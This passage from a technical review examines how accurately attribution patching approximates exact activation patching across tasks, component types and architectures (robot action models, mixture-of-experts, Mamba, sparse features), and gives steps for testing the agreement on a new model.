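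Comparing Greater-Than with factual recall partly avoids this problem, because both use random tokens. The error is still about twice as large on factual recall as on Greater-Than in Pythia-410M, and almost three times as large in Llama-3.1-8B. But replacing the token at a given position may not matter equally in both tasks. In the Greater-Than sentence, position 3 is an ordinary word such as "lasted" or "from", while in a short factual prompt it may be part of the subject's name.

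The Greater-Than figure for Gemma-2-2B is unreliable. Zhang and Wang explain in a note under their table that the task requires patching a single token for a two-digit number, but Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers into several tokens. They leave most of that row blank for this reason but still print an error of 7.4%. The note also conflicts with their description of the corruption, since position 3 isn't the number. The 7.4% matches the median error over all heads in their general test of the same model, although that may be a coincidence. Without it, the errors for Gemma-2-2B range from 17% to 52%, still a wider spread than between models on either of the other tasks.

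The choice of heads matters even more than the choice of task. Over 55 factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median relative error was 4.1% across all heads, compared with 68.7% for the top five. The two statistics' different denominators can't explain the gap. The top-five error is a share of the full range, which is normally at least as large as any single head's effect, so dividing by each head's own effect would make the error larger. A likely reason for the gap is that most heads play little part in the task. Their activations barely change between the two prompts, and the approximation works well for small patches. A low median error over all heads is therefore weak evidence that the approximation is accurate for the few heads that a circuit study depends on.

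### Which heads does the ranking miss?

Zhang and Wang also checked whether attribution patching identifies the most important heads. On the indirect-object task, top-5 recall was between 78% and 88% in four models, so the estimates usually identified about four of the five most important heads. On Greater-Than, recall was about 70% in GPT-2 small and 75% in Pythia-410M. On factual recall, it fell to 47% in Gemma-2-2B, 46% in Llama-3.1-8B and 31% in Pythia-410M, so the estimates missed more than half of the top five heads. These results are still far better than chance, since choosing five of Pythia-410M's 384 heads at random would find about 1% of the top five.

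The Kendall correlation measures how well the two methods agree on the whole ranking of heads. It is the share of all pairs of heads that the methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35, for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, to 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall. If there are no ties, these values mean that the methods agree on the order of 68% and 86% of pairs.

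The setting with the best overall ranking thus has a top-5 recall below half, and its estimates for the top heads are off by 52% of the range. Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task has the worst overall ranking but a top-5 recall of 82%. The Kendall correlation compares heads in pairs, and most pairs contain at least one head that hardly affects the task, so it mainly reflects the order of unimportant heads. It also uses each head's average score over all prompts, which smooths out errors on individual prompts.

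| Model and task | Kendall correlation | Top-5 recall | Error on top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.57 | 88% | 18% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 0.35 | 82% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 0.41 | 78% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 0.65 | 87% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 0.72 | 47% | 52% |

An estimated ranking that mostly matches the exact one can also leave out an important head. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th by exact effect on the indirect-object task but 27th by estimate. Zhang and Wang found that the two rankings shared 93% of their top 15 heads, 95% of their top 20 and 96% of their top 26. Only one head is missing each time, and it must be this one. A researcher who kept the 26 heads with the largest estimates, to match the size of the published circuit, would have missed it by one place.

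### Do the errors follow a pattern?

Evidence that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 suggests that much of the error is systematic, so averaging over more prompts would not remove it. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another.

The researchers tested this more thoroughly on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They divided 50 groups of prompts into two halves and compared each head's error in one half with its error in the other. The correlation was about 0.8 on factual recall in both models, 0.69 on the indirect-object task, and around 0.6 on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. These figures cover only the 87 to 137 heads per setting that had exact measurements in both halves. The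 researchers chose which heads to measure by the size of each head's estimate.

The errors also tend to have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues averaged effects over prompts, then added up the heads' errors with and without their signs. The signed total was 81% to 96% of the unsigned total, so few of the errors offset each other. Averaging can still help with false negatives from cancellation, but it can't remove an error that has the same sign on every prompt.

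Errors aren't always concentrated in a few components with large estimates. Zhang and colleagues also studied MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons, and replaced the largest estimates with exact measurements until the relative error fell to 1%. This took 32 measurements per layer on subject–verb agreement, 2,416 on the indirect-object task and 5,664 on factual recall, although the relative error on the last two tasks started below 2%. The remaining errors on those two tasks must be spread over many neurons or lie in neurons with small estimates, which checking only the largest estimates would miss.

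In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found the largest errors on the indirect-object task in layers 11 to 15, which they identify as the layers of that task's circuit. This fits the contrast between the low median error and the high error on the top five heads, because in both results the approximation is least reliable in the parts of the model that matter most for the task.

### Agreement by component type

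Zhang and Wang's general tests used factual prompts and covered several types of component. The table gives the median relative error over all pairs of component and prompt.

| Component | Median relative error |
|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4.1% (Pythia-410M), 5.1% (GPT-2 small), 5.4% (Qwen2.5-1.5B), 7.4% (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Neurons after the activation function | 4.3% (Pythia-410M), 6.2% (Pythia-2.8B) |
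| Neurons before the activation function | 32.8% (GPT-2 small), 35.2% (Pythia-410M), 35.4% (Pythia-2.8B) |
| Whole residual stream | 42.1% (GPT-2 small), 45.4% (Pythia-410M) |
| MLP layer output | 45.6% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |

The error varies much more between component types than between models. Pre-activation neurons have errors of around a third in all three models, and residual streams have errors above 40% in the two models where they were tested. The metric also matters less than the component type. For pre-activation neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error varied by less than 8 percentage points across five metrics.

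Agreement for MLP layer outputs was poor in Qwen2.5-1.5B, at 46%, but Nanda found that most of them were fine in GPT-2 small. The two results differ in model, task and corruption, and Nanda judged agreement by eye, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap. For MLP layers in a new model, the measured figure is the safer guide.

Estimates for single neurons are also accurate in larger models. Across 30 groups of prompts on Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found relative errors of 1.5% on the indirect-object task, 1.8% on factual recall and 1.4% on subject–verb agreement. They don't specify whether they patched before or after the activation function, but errors this small are closer to the post-activation results. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the plain estimates were within 2% on four of six combinations of model and task, and 16 exact measurements per layer were enough to bring the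 other two within 2%. For neurons, unlike attention heads, factual recall was not much harder to estimate than the other tasks. Relative error is a total over all neurons, so the estimates for a few could still be poor.

The best agreement so far is for sparse features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active on any input. Zhang and Wang applied pretrained autoencoders to the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layers 5 and 9, using 50 indirect-object prompts. For roughly 2,500 features per layer with a measurable effect, the correlation between estimates and exact effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. Each feature is a small part of the stream, so patching one is a much smaller change than patching the whole stream. But the correlation would be just as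 high if every estimate were too large or too small by the same factor, and these results cover only two layers of one small model on one task.

In a standard language model, the error for a typical head output or post-activation neuron will probably be a few percent. Estimates for queries and keys need more caution because of saturation. For the most important heads, the error depends more on the task. It is around 15% to 20% of the range on the indirect-object task and 40% to 70% on factual recall, where the estimated top five heads may include only two of the correct ones. The estimates are worst for residual streams and MLP layers, but exact patching also takes the least compute there. GPT-2 small has only 12 MLP layers, so patching each of them across all positions takes 12 forward passes per pair of prompts.

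## In which architectures does the approximation break down?

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) provides the clearest published contrast between architectures. It compares estimated and exact effects in two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The correlation between them was 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

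### Two robot models

The models are GR00T N1.7, from NVIDIA, and π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Each has a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction, and a second transformer, the action expert, that produces the movements. Language can affect the robot only through the connection between the two, because the action expert doesn't receive the instruction directly.

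GR00T makes this connection through dedicated cross-attention layers. Its action expert has 32 layers that alternate between self-attention, in which action tokens attend to each other, and cross-attention, in which they take in information from the vision-language model. A mask allows attention to the language tokens only at every fourth layer. In π0.5, the action expert runs alongside the vision-language model, layer by layer, and each action token attends to the language, the images and the other action tokens in a single attention operation, so there are no separate cross-attention layers.

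Both action experts use flow matching, a method related to diffusion. The network starts from random noise and moves it towards an action in small steps. In training, it receives a mixture of a noise sample *x*₀ and a demonstrated action *x*₁, and learns to predict the velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀. Wulff and Cangelosi used the squared error of this prediction as their metric.

They sampled 10,000 time steps from LIBERO-10, a set of recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks, and corrupted only the instruction. They made five kinds of change:

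- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general term, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

They patched the action expert just after the output projection of each layer's self-attention block. They call this location the residual stream, but also say that patching there isolates the contribution of self-attention. Which of the two they patched could matter, because typical approximation errors in language models are 4% to 7% for attention head outputs and over 40% for whole residual streams.

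| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without direction changes | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The worst disagreements in π0.5 came from reversing directions. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign, and the exact effects were at least 38 times as large in magnitude, probably over a hundred times in most of these layers. Leaving out the reversals improved the agreement in ranking somewhat but hardly changed the Pearson correlation, so they don't explain all of the disagreement.

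The correlation for GR00T also doesn't fully establish that the approximation agrees with the exact method. Wulff and Cangelosi don't report a slope, so the estimates could all be too small. They also pooled the data over layers. GR00T's early layers have much larger effects than its late ones, so an approximation that captured only this trend could still achieve a high correlation.

### Is the architecture responsible?

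The correlation and p-value reported for π0.5 imply 62 or 63 data points. Sixty-three would fit seven versions of the instruction at each of nine layers, because the synonyms and the general terms can each replace either nouns or verbs. With that many points, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.33. Effects in different layers of the same model aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The data rule out agreement close to GR00T's, but not a weak positive relationship. Without the direction changes, the interval for the Spearman correlation is about −0.02 to 0.49.

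Wulff and Cangelosi also used the estimates to choose which layers to patch exactly, so for either model, the comparison could be missing layers with a small estimate but a large exact effect.

Joint attention could plausibly make the approximation worse. In π0.5, language tokens compete with image and action tokens in the same softmax, so it may saturate more often. But one model of each design isn't enough to separate this explanation from the many other differences between the models, including their vision-language models, their action experts, and the teams that fine-tuned and released the checkpoints. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between architecture and language sensitivity as a hypothesis, and conclude only that the reliability of attribution patching depends on the model.

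They also give two accounts of where the approximation fails in π0.5. In one passage, the gap between estimated and exact effects is widest in early layers such as 0, 1 and 5, and they suggest that nonlinear interactions build up over the many layers that follow. In another, setting aside the direction changes, the estimates track the exact effects reasonably well in early layers and fall further short in later ones. A buildup of nonlinear interactions predicts the first pattern but doesn't explain the second, because a patch in a late layer passes through few further layers.

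Numerical precision is another possible cause. Both models ran at the precision of their released checkpoints, and that precision can vary between parts of a model. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding could distort estimates as small as 0.0002, but it is unlikely to produce an exact effect of −0.35.

An implementation fault could also explain the result. Wulff and Cangelosi ran both models through the same code, with a separate wrapper for each that specified the layers, the activations to patch and the metric. The good agreement for GR00T suggests that the shared code works, but a mistake in the π0.5 wrapper would affect only π0.5. For instance, the wrapper might take the gradient at one point in the layer and patch at another. Flow models add another risk, because each run needs a noise sample and a time *t*. If the patched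 and unpatched runs used different noise, the "exact effect" would include the effect of changing the noise.

Two checks would help to separate these explanations. The first is to replace an activation with its own value. The exact effect should be zero, and any other result would point to mismatched noise or another difference between runs. The second is to make the patch smaller. The ratio of exact effect to estimate should then approach 1 if curvature is the cause, but it will not if the gradient comes from the wrong place. If π0.5 passed both checks, the next step would be to test several models with each type of connection, to see whether the architecture is responsible.

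### Flow and diffusion models

The squared error is a source of curvature in its own right. Suppose the model predicts a velocity *v* on the starting run, the target is *v*\*, and a patch changes the prediction by *u*. If the network is perfectly linear, then

exact effect = 2(*v* − *v*\*) · *u* + ‖*u*‖²

The estimate contains only the first term. The missing ‖*u*‖² is the squared size of the change in the prediction, and it is always positive.

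For example, suppose the target is 1.0, and the model predicts 0.9 with the clean instruction and 0.5 with the corrupted one. A patch that moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01, so the exact effect is −0.24, but the estimate is −0.40. A patch that moves the prediction from 0.9 to 0.5 has an exact effect of +0.24, but the estimate is only +0.08, and it would be zero if the clean prediction were exactly right. KL divergence fails as a metric for the same reason.

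Individual predictions are rarely exact, because the target depends on a random noise sample that the network can't fully recover from the mixture. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the errors of a perfectly trained flow model, which predicts the average of all velocities compatible with its input, average to zero over the noise. For any patch into the clean run, the average estimate is then also zero, while the average exact effect is the average of ‖*u*‖². Estimates in this direction therefore become less informative as the model fits its data better.

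Whether this contributed to the failure in π0.5 depends on the direction of the patch, which Wulff and Cangelosi describe in two ways. In their equations, the patch moves clean activations into the corrupted run. In that case, the missing term makes the exact effect more positive than the estimate, but for direction changes the exact effects were far more negative, so something else must be responsible. Elsewhere, they describe the estimates as the effect of inserting corrupted activations. If they patched in that direction and reversed the sign, we would expect near-zero estimates from a model that fits its data well. GR00T has the same loss and doesn't show the same failure, so the loss alone can't explain the difference unless π0.5 fits the demonstrations more closely. Repeating the comparison with one coordinate of the predicted velocity as the metric would remove this source of curvature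 and show how much of the error comes from the network.

Both robot results are for a single velocity prediction. A complete robot movement and an image from a diffusion model each take several predictions in a row, and a patch in an early step changes the input to every later step. The gradient of the finished output therefore passes through the network many times, so the errors are probably larger than for a single step, but the comparison on GR00T and π0.5 doesn't test this.

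### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, each routed layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the *k* experts with the highest scores run. When one expert displaces another from the top *k*, the output can jump, and a gradient does not capture the jump.

Suppose *k* = 1, the router scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 1.9, and the selected expert has a weight of 1. Expert A contributes +1.0 to the metric, while B would contribute −0.5. A patch that adds 0.3 to B's score replaces A with B, so the exact effect is −1.5. The estimate is zero, because a sufficiently small change in B's score leaves A selected and the output unchanged. The higher derivatives are also zero, so adding a quadratic term doesn't help. If the patch adds only 0.05, the exact effect is zero and the estimate is correct. Error from curvature grows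 gradually as the patch gets larger, but this error jumps from 0 to 1.5 when the patch crosses 0.1.

The omission comes from how backpropagation treats these models. *ProbMoE* (2026), a paper on training them, writes a layer's output as a sum over every possible set of *k* experts, with each set's output multiplied by 1 if that set is selected and 0 otherwise. The derivative of this sum has one part for changes in the selected set's output and another for changes in the selection itself. Standard training drops the second part by treating the selection as fixed. But two nearly identical inputs on either side of a switching boundary can go to substantially different experts, as *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out.

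Taking gradients at more points along the patch doesn't recover the missing part. If *F*(*t*) is the metric after a fraction *t* of the patch, then

*F*(1) − *F*(0) = ∫ *F*′(*t*) d*t* + the sum of the jumps

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Averaging many gradients gives a better approximation of the integral but leaves out the jumps. In the example, the integral is zero and the jump is −1.5.

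In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this error in two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it. In each routed layer, Qwen selects eight of 256 experts per token and Gemma selects eight of 128. The researchers chose three layers and replaced one selected expert with an unselected one in one, two or all three of them, at the last position of a multiple-choice question. Routing in all other layers could change in response. The metric was the logit of the reference answer minus that of its strongest competitor.

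In a test on 24 questions, 32 combinations of two or three replacements were ranked by estimated effect, and the ranking was compared with exact effects. A first-order estimate found 54.2% of the five most influential combinations in Qwen and 62.5% in Gemma, compared with 16% by chance. Many of its wrong picks had effects close to those of the combinations it missed. The five combinations it chose had 79% of the total effect of the best five in Qwen and 85% in Gemma.

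These misses come from combining replacements as well as from routing. The effects of replacing several experts don't simply add up, so even when Xu and colleagues measured each replacement exactly and summed the effects, recall was only 69.2% in Qwen and 76.7% in Gemma. Any method that scores components one at a time has this problem. Because the test involves combinations, these recall figures aren't directly comparable with those for single attention heads.

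The strongest evidence that routing matters comes from a test that kept it from changing which experts were selected in later layers. The test used a more accurate approximation, based on the slope and curvature at five points along the patch, and ran the same interventions with those selections fixed. The weights of the selected experts could still change.

| Average error (logits) | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
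|---|---|---|
| Later selections free | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Later selections fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Fixing the selections removed about 99% of the error and helped on every question. The interventions still had more than 90% of their usual average effect, so the error didn't fall merely because there was less to predict. On a matched set of interventions, going from five points to twenty left the error at 0.057 in Qwen and lowered it only from 0.115 to 0.113 in Gemma.

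Ordinary curvature also causes errors in the plain first-order estimate. Across three sets of questions (158 in total), the five-point version reduced the error by 7% to 10% in Qwen and 23% to 37% in Gemma, so most of the error in both models seems to come from switching between experts.

Integrated gradients, another gradient method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one, and its scores should add up to the change in output between the two. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), Nguyen found a large and unstable discrepancy in this sum when a mixture-of-experts model recomputed its routing along the path. Holding the routing fixed reduced the discrepancy substantially. However, the size of the discrepancy was a poor indicator of whether the rankings were useful, since the same rankings passed tests in which Nguyen deleted or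 inserted the highest-scoring inputs.

Fixing the routing makes the approximation more accurate, but it also changes the intervention, so the exact effect no longer includes what happens when a later layer selects a different expert. Researchers who want to know what a component does in the deployed model usually need to include those changes. An estimate made with fixed routing should be compared with an exact effect also computed with fixed routing, and a good match doesn't show that the estimate is accurate when routing is free.

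Xu and colleagues' measurements cover replaced experts at the final position. Patching one attention head may disturb the routers less, but it can affect every routed layer and position that follows. How often the patch changes which experts are selected depends on the gap in router score between the last expert selected and the first one left out. Researchers can check this by comparing the selected experts before and after each exact patch.

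### State-space models

Mamba is a language model without attention. It passes information between positions through a hidden state, a set of numbers that each layer updates one token at a time:

*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the input at position *t*, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *A*ₜ sets how much of the old state remains, and *B*ₜ sets how the new input enters it. A third quantity, *C*ₜ, sets how the layer converts the state into an output. All three depend on the input, which distinguishes Mamba from earlier state-space models.

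These equations suggest that the accuracy of attribution patching depends on where the patch is applied. If a patch changes only the hidden state at one position, each later state in that layer changes by the original change multiplied by the *A* values in between. This relationship is exactly linear, even over thousands of tokens. The layer's output is also linear in the state, so any error must come from later layers.

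A patch to the layer's input is different because it changes *A*, *B*, *C* and *x* together. These quantities are multiplied, so their changes interact, and *A* is an exponential function of a step size Δ that the layer computes from its input. In simplified form, *A* = exp(−Δ). Suppose Δ is 3 at some position, so the layer keeps only 5% of the old state, and a patch reduces Δ to 0.1, so the layer keeps 90%. The exact change in *A* is +0.855, but the estimate is +0.144, about a sixth as large. The estimate is too small because it uses the slope at Δ = 3, where the curve is nearly flat. A saturated softmax causes the same kind of error.

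Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) come closest to a test in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, a study of a 370-million-parameter Mamba model on a three-name version of the indirect-object task. They scored the connections between layers with gradients averaged over several points along the patch, kept the smallest set that gave at least 85% accuracy, and then pruned it with ACDC, a search method based on activation patching.

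The two methods agreed on the main result. Exact patching of layer inputs had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39, and the gradient scores also highlighted layer 39. The gradient method gave very small scores to the connections from layer 39 at every position except the last. Removing all these connections directly tested those scores and reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plotted the gradient scores and the measured effects of connections in Mamba, but they didn't calculate a correlation. The plots aren't a clean comparison, because the measured effects come from the ACDC run, which removes connections as it goes. The gradient scores are also averaged over several points, so they should be more accurate than those from ordinary attribution patching. There appears to be no published numerical comparison of gradient scores and measured effects on Mamba.

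*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) extends attribution to VMamba, an image-processing relative of Mamba. Kakati and Puhan argue that attribution is difficult there because the input controls both which features enter the state and how the state carries them forward. Their method uses special rules for these interactions, and its scores add up almost exactly to the change in the model's output. But scores with the right total can still be wrong for each component, as when two components have exact effects of 3 and 1 but receive scores of 1 and 3.

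### Image networks

These predictions about image networks are based on their design. Vision transformers should have the same errors as language models because they use the same softmax attention and normalization. Convolutional networks have no attention, and many use batch normalization, which scales activations by fixed amounts after training. A patch doesn't change those amounts, so batch normalization causes no approximation error, unlike LayerNorm in a transformer.

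Convolutional networks often contain max pooling, which passes on the largest value in a small region of the image. If two values are 2.0 and 1.9, adding 0.3 to the second raises the output from 2.0 to 2.2, but the estimated change is zero because only the largest value has a nonzero gradient. The output changes continuously, so the error in the pooled value can't exceed the size of the patch, whereas with expert routing even a tiny patch can cause a large change in the output.

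Images also make it harder to keep patches small. Changing one name in a sentence gives a natural and closely matched input, but photographs often have no equivalent edit. Researchers may instead blur or grey out part of the image, which can change many activations at once.

### Sparse features

Researchers most need an approximation for sparse features, because there are so many of them. The autoencoders that Zhang and Wang used on GPT-2 small have 24,576 features for a residual stream of 768 dimensions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) builds whole circuits from such features. Zhang and colleagues say that activation patching takes the most compute on sparse features, and they leave these features for future work.

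At layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small, the estimates were nearly perfect for single features but poor for whole residual streams. A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a metric is the square of a sum that starts at 1, and patching each of 50 features adds 0.02 to the sum. For one feature, the exact effect is 0.0404 and the estimate is 0.04, an error of 1%. Patching all 50 raises the sum to 2, so the exact effect is 3, but the estimates add up to only 2, an error of 33%. Even when estimates for individual features are accurate, their total may not reliably predict the effect of removing a whole group.

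The GPT-2 test may also have covered only the easier cases. Zhang and Wang say they included every feature with a measurable effect, but the total for layer 9 is exactly 2,500, an average of 50 for each of the 50 prompts. This suggests that they limited the number of features per prompt, although they don't mention a limit. If they chose those features by estimated effect, the test would have left out the false negatives.

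These results apply to a feature's effect on the model's output. Estimating one feature's effect on another, as when tracing connections, is harder because the path passes through the second feature's encoder. The autoencoders in the GPT-2 test use JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves the input unchanged above it. If the threshold is 1.0 and the input is 0.9, a patch that adds 0.3 takes the feature from 0 to 1.2, but the estimated change is zero. Some other autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the most active features, so features compete with each other much as experts do. Zhang and Wang identify the encoder as an additional source of curvature but don't measure the error it causes.

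## How do you test agreement on a new model?

Agreement between the two methods varies so much with the task, component type and architecture that published figures for one model don't reliably predict agreement on another. You can instead run activation patching on part of the new model and compare the results with the estimates. The seven steps below begin with the setup, because a mismatch or bug there can look like approximation error.

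### A high correlation can hide a missed component

An invented example with ten components shows why a single correlation is not enough.

| Component | Exact effect | Estimate | Rank by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.025 | 7 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.12 | 3 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.09 | 4 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 |
| G | 0.04 | 0.03 | 6 |
| H | 0.02 | 0.015 | 9 |
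| I | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8 |
| J | 0 | 0.01 | 10 |

The correlations are high (Pearson 0.91, Spearman 0.87), even though the estimate for component C, which has the third-largest exact effect, is only 3% of that effect. A researcher who kept the three components with the largest estimates would choose D instead of C, although D's exact effect is a ninth of C's.

The Pearson correlation is high mainly because of A, which accounts for 61% of the variance in the exact effects. Without A, it falls to 0.69. Without C, it rises above 0.999, so the approximation is excellent for every component except C, where it is useless. The Spearman correlation is high because C moves down only four places and no other component moves by more than one. Spearman gives a four-place error the same weight at the top of the ranking as at the bottom.

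### 1. Match the two computations

Both methods need the same pair of inputs, direction, metric and component, and the gradient must come from the run that receives the patch. The equations in Wulff and Cangelosi meet these conditions, and both methods start from the corrupted run. Computing *δ* once and using it for both methods is safest.

Good agreement in one patching direction may not hold in the other. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that estimates from AtP\*, their corrected version of attribution patching, matched the exact effects notably less well for denoising than for noising. They had no satisfactory explanation for this. Changing the metric made little difference in the same tests.

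The exact and approximate methods also have to patch exactly the same component. For a neuron, the estimates can differ greatly depending on whether the code patches before or after the activation function and whether the patch covers one token position or all of them, so both choices need to be recorded.

The next step is to check the sign of the effects. If a component helps the model, patching its clean activation into the corrupted run raises the logit difference, so its effect is positive. If the metric is a loss, the same patch lowers it, so the effect is negative. Mixing up the two sign conventions turns a correlation of 0.9 into −0.9, which is easy to notice unless the code has already taken absolute values.

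Averaging over prompts can cause a subtler mismatch. Kramár and colleagues compute a component's exact contribution by averaging its effects and then taking the absolute value, but they compute its estimated contribution by taking absolute values before averaging. Suppose a component's effect is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. Its exact contribution is 0, but its estimated contribution is 1, even if the estimate is perfect on every prompt. Taking absolute values first suits their aim of not overlooking components, but a test of agreement should average both quantities the same way.

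### 2. Shrink the patch

Patch only a fraction *ε* of the full change, as suggested earlier for the robot model π0.5. To do this, add *εδ* to the activation and calculate

ratio(*ε*) = [*M*(*a* + *εδ*) − *M*(*a*)] / (*ε* × estimate)

At *ε* = 1, this is the exact effect divided by the estimate. As *ε* shrinks, the curve looks more and more like a straight line, so for a smooth component the ratio must approach 1. From the Taylor expansion,

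ratio(*ε*) = 1 + *ε* · *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* / (2 × estimate) + smaller terms

When *ε* is close to zero, making it ten times smaller should therefore bring the ratio about ten times closer to 1. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| *ε* | Saturated softmax | Gradient eight times too small | Hard switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5 | 9.60 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 8.16 | −24 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 8.02 | 1.00 |
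| 0.001 | 1.004 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

The small-step test checks whether the gradient is correct, but it doesn't measure how accurate the estimate is for the full patch. In the earlier saturated softmax example, an attention score starts 6 points ahead and ends 2 points behind. The ratio approaches 1 as the step shrinks, so the code is correct and the component passes the test. Its exact effect for the full patch is still 44.5 times the estimate, because of curvature.

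In the next column, the metric curves only slightly, but the code takes the gradient of the average metric over a batch of eight prompts. This divides each prompt's gradient by eight, so the ratio settles at 8. If the gradient comes from the wrong layer or the wrong side of a projection, the ratio usually settles at a different wrong value for each component.

In the last column, the estimate is 0.2 and the metric drops by 0.5 at 2% of the way along the patch, as can happen when one expert replaces another. The ratio moves further from 1 as the patch shrinks, because the drop stays the same size while the denominator gets smaller. Once the patch is too short to reach the switch, the ratio is 1. If the switch is closer to the start than the smallest *ε* tested, the ratio never settles at 1, and the result looks much like a bug. Comparing the selected experts before and after the patch can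 distinguish a switch from a bug.

Twenty components at four values of *ε* take only 80 forward passes per pair of inputs. The sample should include components of every type, from early and late layers, with estimates clearly different from zero. If an estimate is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, but the exact effect divided by *ε* should still approach zero as *ε* shrinks.

### 3. Measure the numerical noise

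An exact effect is the difference between two runs' metrics, which are often almost equal, so rounding error can be larger than the effect. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If a model outputs two logits in this range in bfloat16, their difference can only change in steps of 0.125, so a component with a true effect of 0.03 will usually appear to have none. In FP32, the standard 32-bit format, the gap in this range is only about 0.000002.

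The estimate doesn't require subtracting two nearly equal metrics, so in low precision it can be more accurate than the exact measurement for components with small effects. Noise in the exact measurements also lowers their correlation with the estimates. If the noise has the same variance as the true effects, even a perfect estimate will have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured values.

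You can measure the noise by repeating a sample of the exact runs in higher precision and seeing how much the effects change. Repeating them at the same precision may not reveal the noise, because the rounding can be identical each time. When Zhang and colleagues repeated some of their measurements on attention heads, they got exactly the same values.

Zhang and colleagues ran their models in FP32 and turned off TF32, a setting on NVIDIA chips that speeds up matrix multiplication by rounding its inputs. They then recalculated the readout, the final step from hidden states to logits, in 64-bit precision (FP64). This noticeably changed the results for single neurons, whose effects are small. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B, the measured benefit of a correction they were testing fell from 17.4% to 10.1% when they scored the original results against the FP64 values. When the correction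 also used measurements from the FP64 readout, the benefit was 16.3%, so most of the drop came from rounding in the FP32 measurements.

This check doesn't detect rounding inside the layers, because the rest of the model still ran in FP32. Running the whole model in FP64 would detect it, but the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model take up about 72 GB in that format. A researcher without enough memory could do this on a smaller model from the same family.

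The typical change between precisions gives a noise floor. A reasonable rule is to treat any exact effect smaller than about three times that floor as zero and leave it out when calculating ratios and sign agreement.

### 4. Measure the top estimates and a sample of the rest

If the model is small enough, you can measure every component. Zhang and colleagues patched all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B on a single GPU in 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task. At that rate, all 42 layers would take about 40 to 90 minutes per prompt. If that is too long for a whole study, measuring every neuron in one or two layers still gives the true top-k recall for those layers.

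Otherwise, you can measure the components with the largest estimates and a random sample of the others. Measuring only those with the largest estimates shows how accurate the method is for the components it selects, but can't reveal false negatives. In the ten-component example, the five largest estimates are for A, B, D, E and F. The correlation for these five is above 0.999, but they don't include C, the false negative.

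The errors in the largest estimates are also poor predictors of the errors in the others. Zhang and colleagues measured the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in a layer, took their median error, and adjusted every other estimate by that amount. This increased the average error in eight of nine model-task combinations, and nearly doubled it on two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B. Adjusting by the median error of a more representative sample reduced the average error.

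To get that sample, they sorted the neurons by the size of the estimate, divided them into eight equal groups, and drew eight neurons from each. They used the 192 measurements left after these 64 on the largest estimates. Sampling from every group covers the whole ranking, although a plain random sample worked about as well on Gemma-2-9B. Adding queries and keys whose patches greatly change an attention weight also makes sense, since they made up many of the false negatives in Pythia-12B.

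Combining the results requires weighting each component by how many it represents. If the sample includes 1 in 50 of the components outside the top group and one of them has a large effect, there are probably about 50 like it. Counting it as a single miss would make recall look much better than it is.

A small sample can still miss a rare failure. In the example, if you check the five components with the largest estimates and then two of the remaining five at random, you would find C only 40% of the time.

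### 5. Report several statistics for each group

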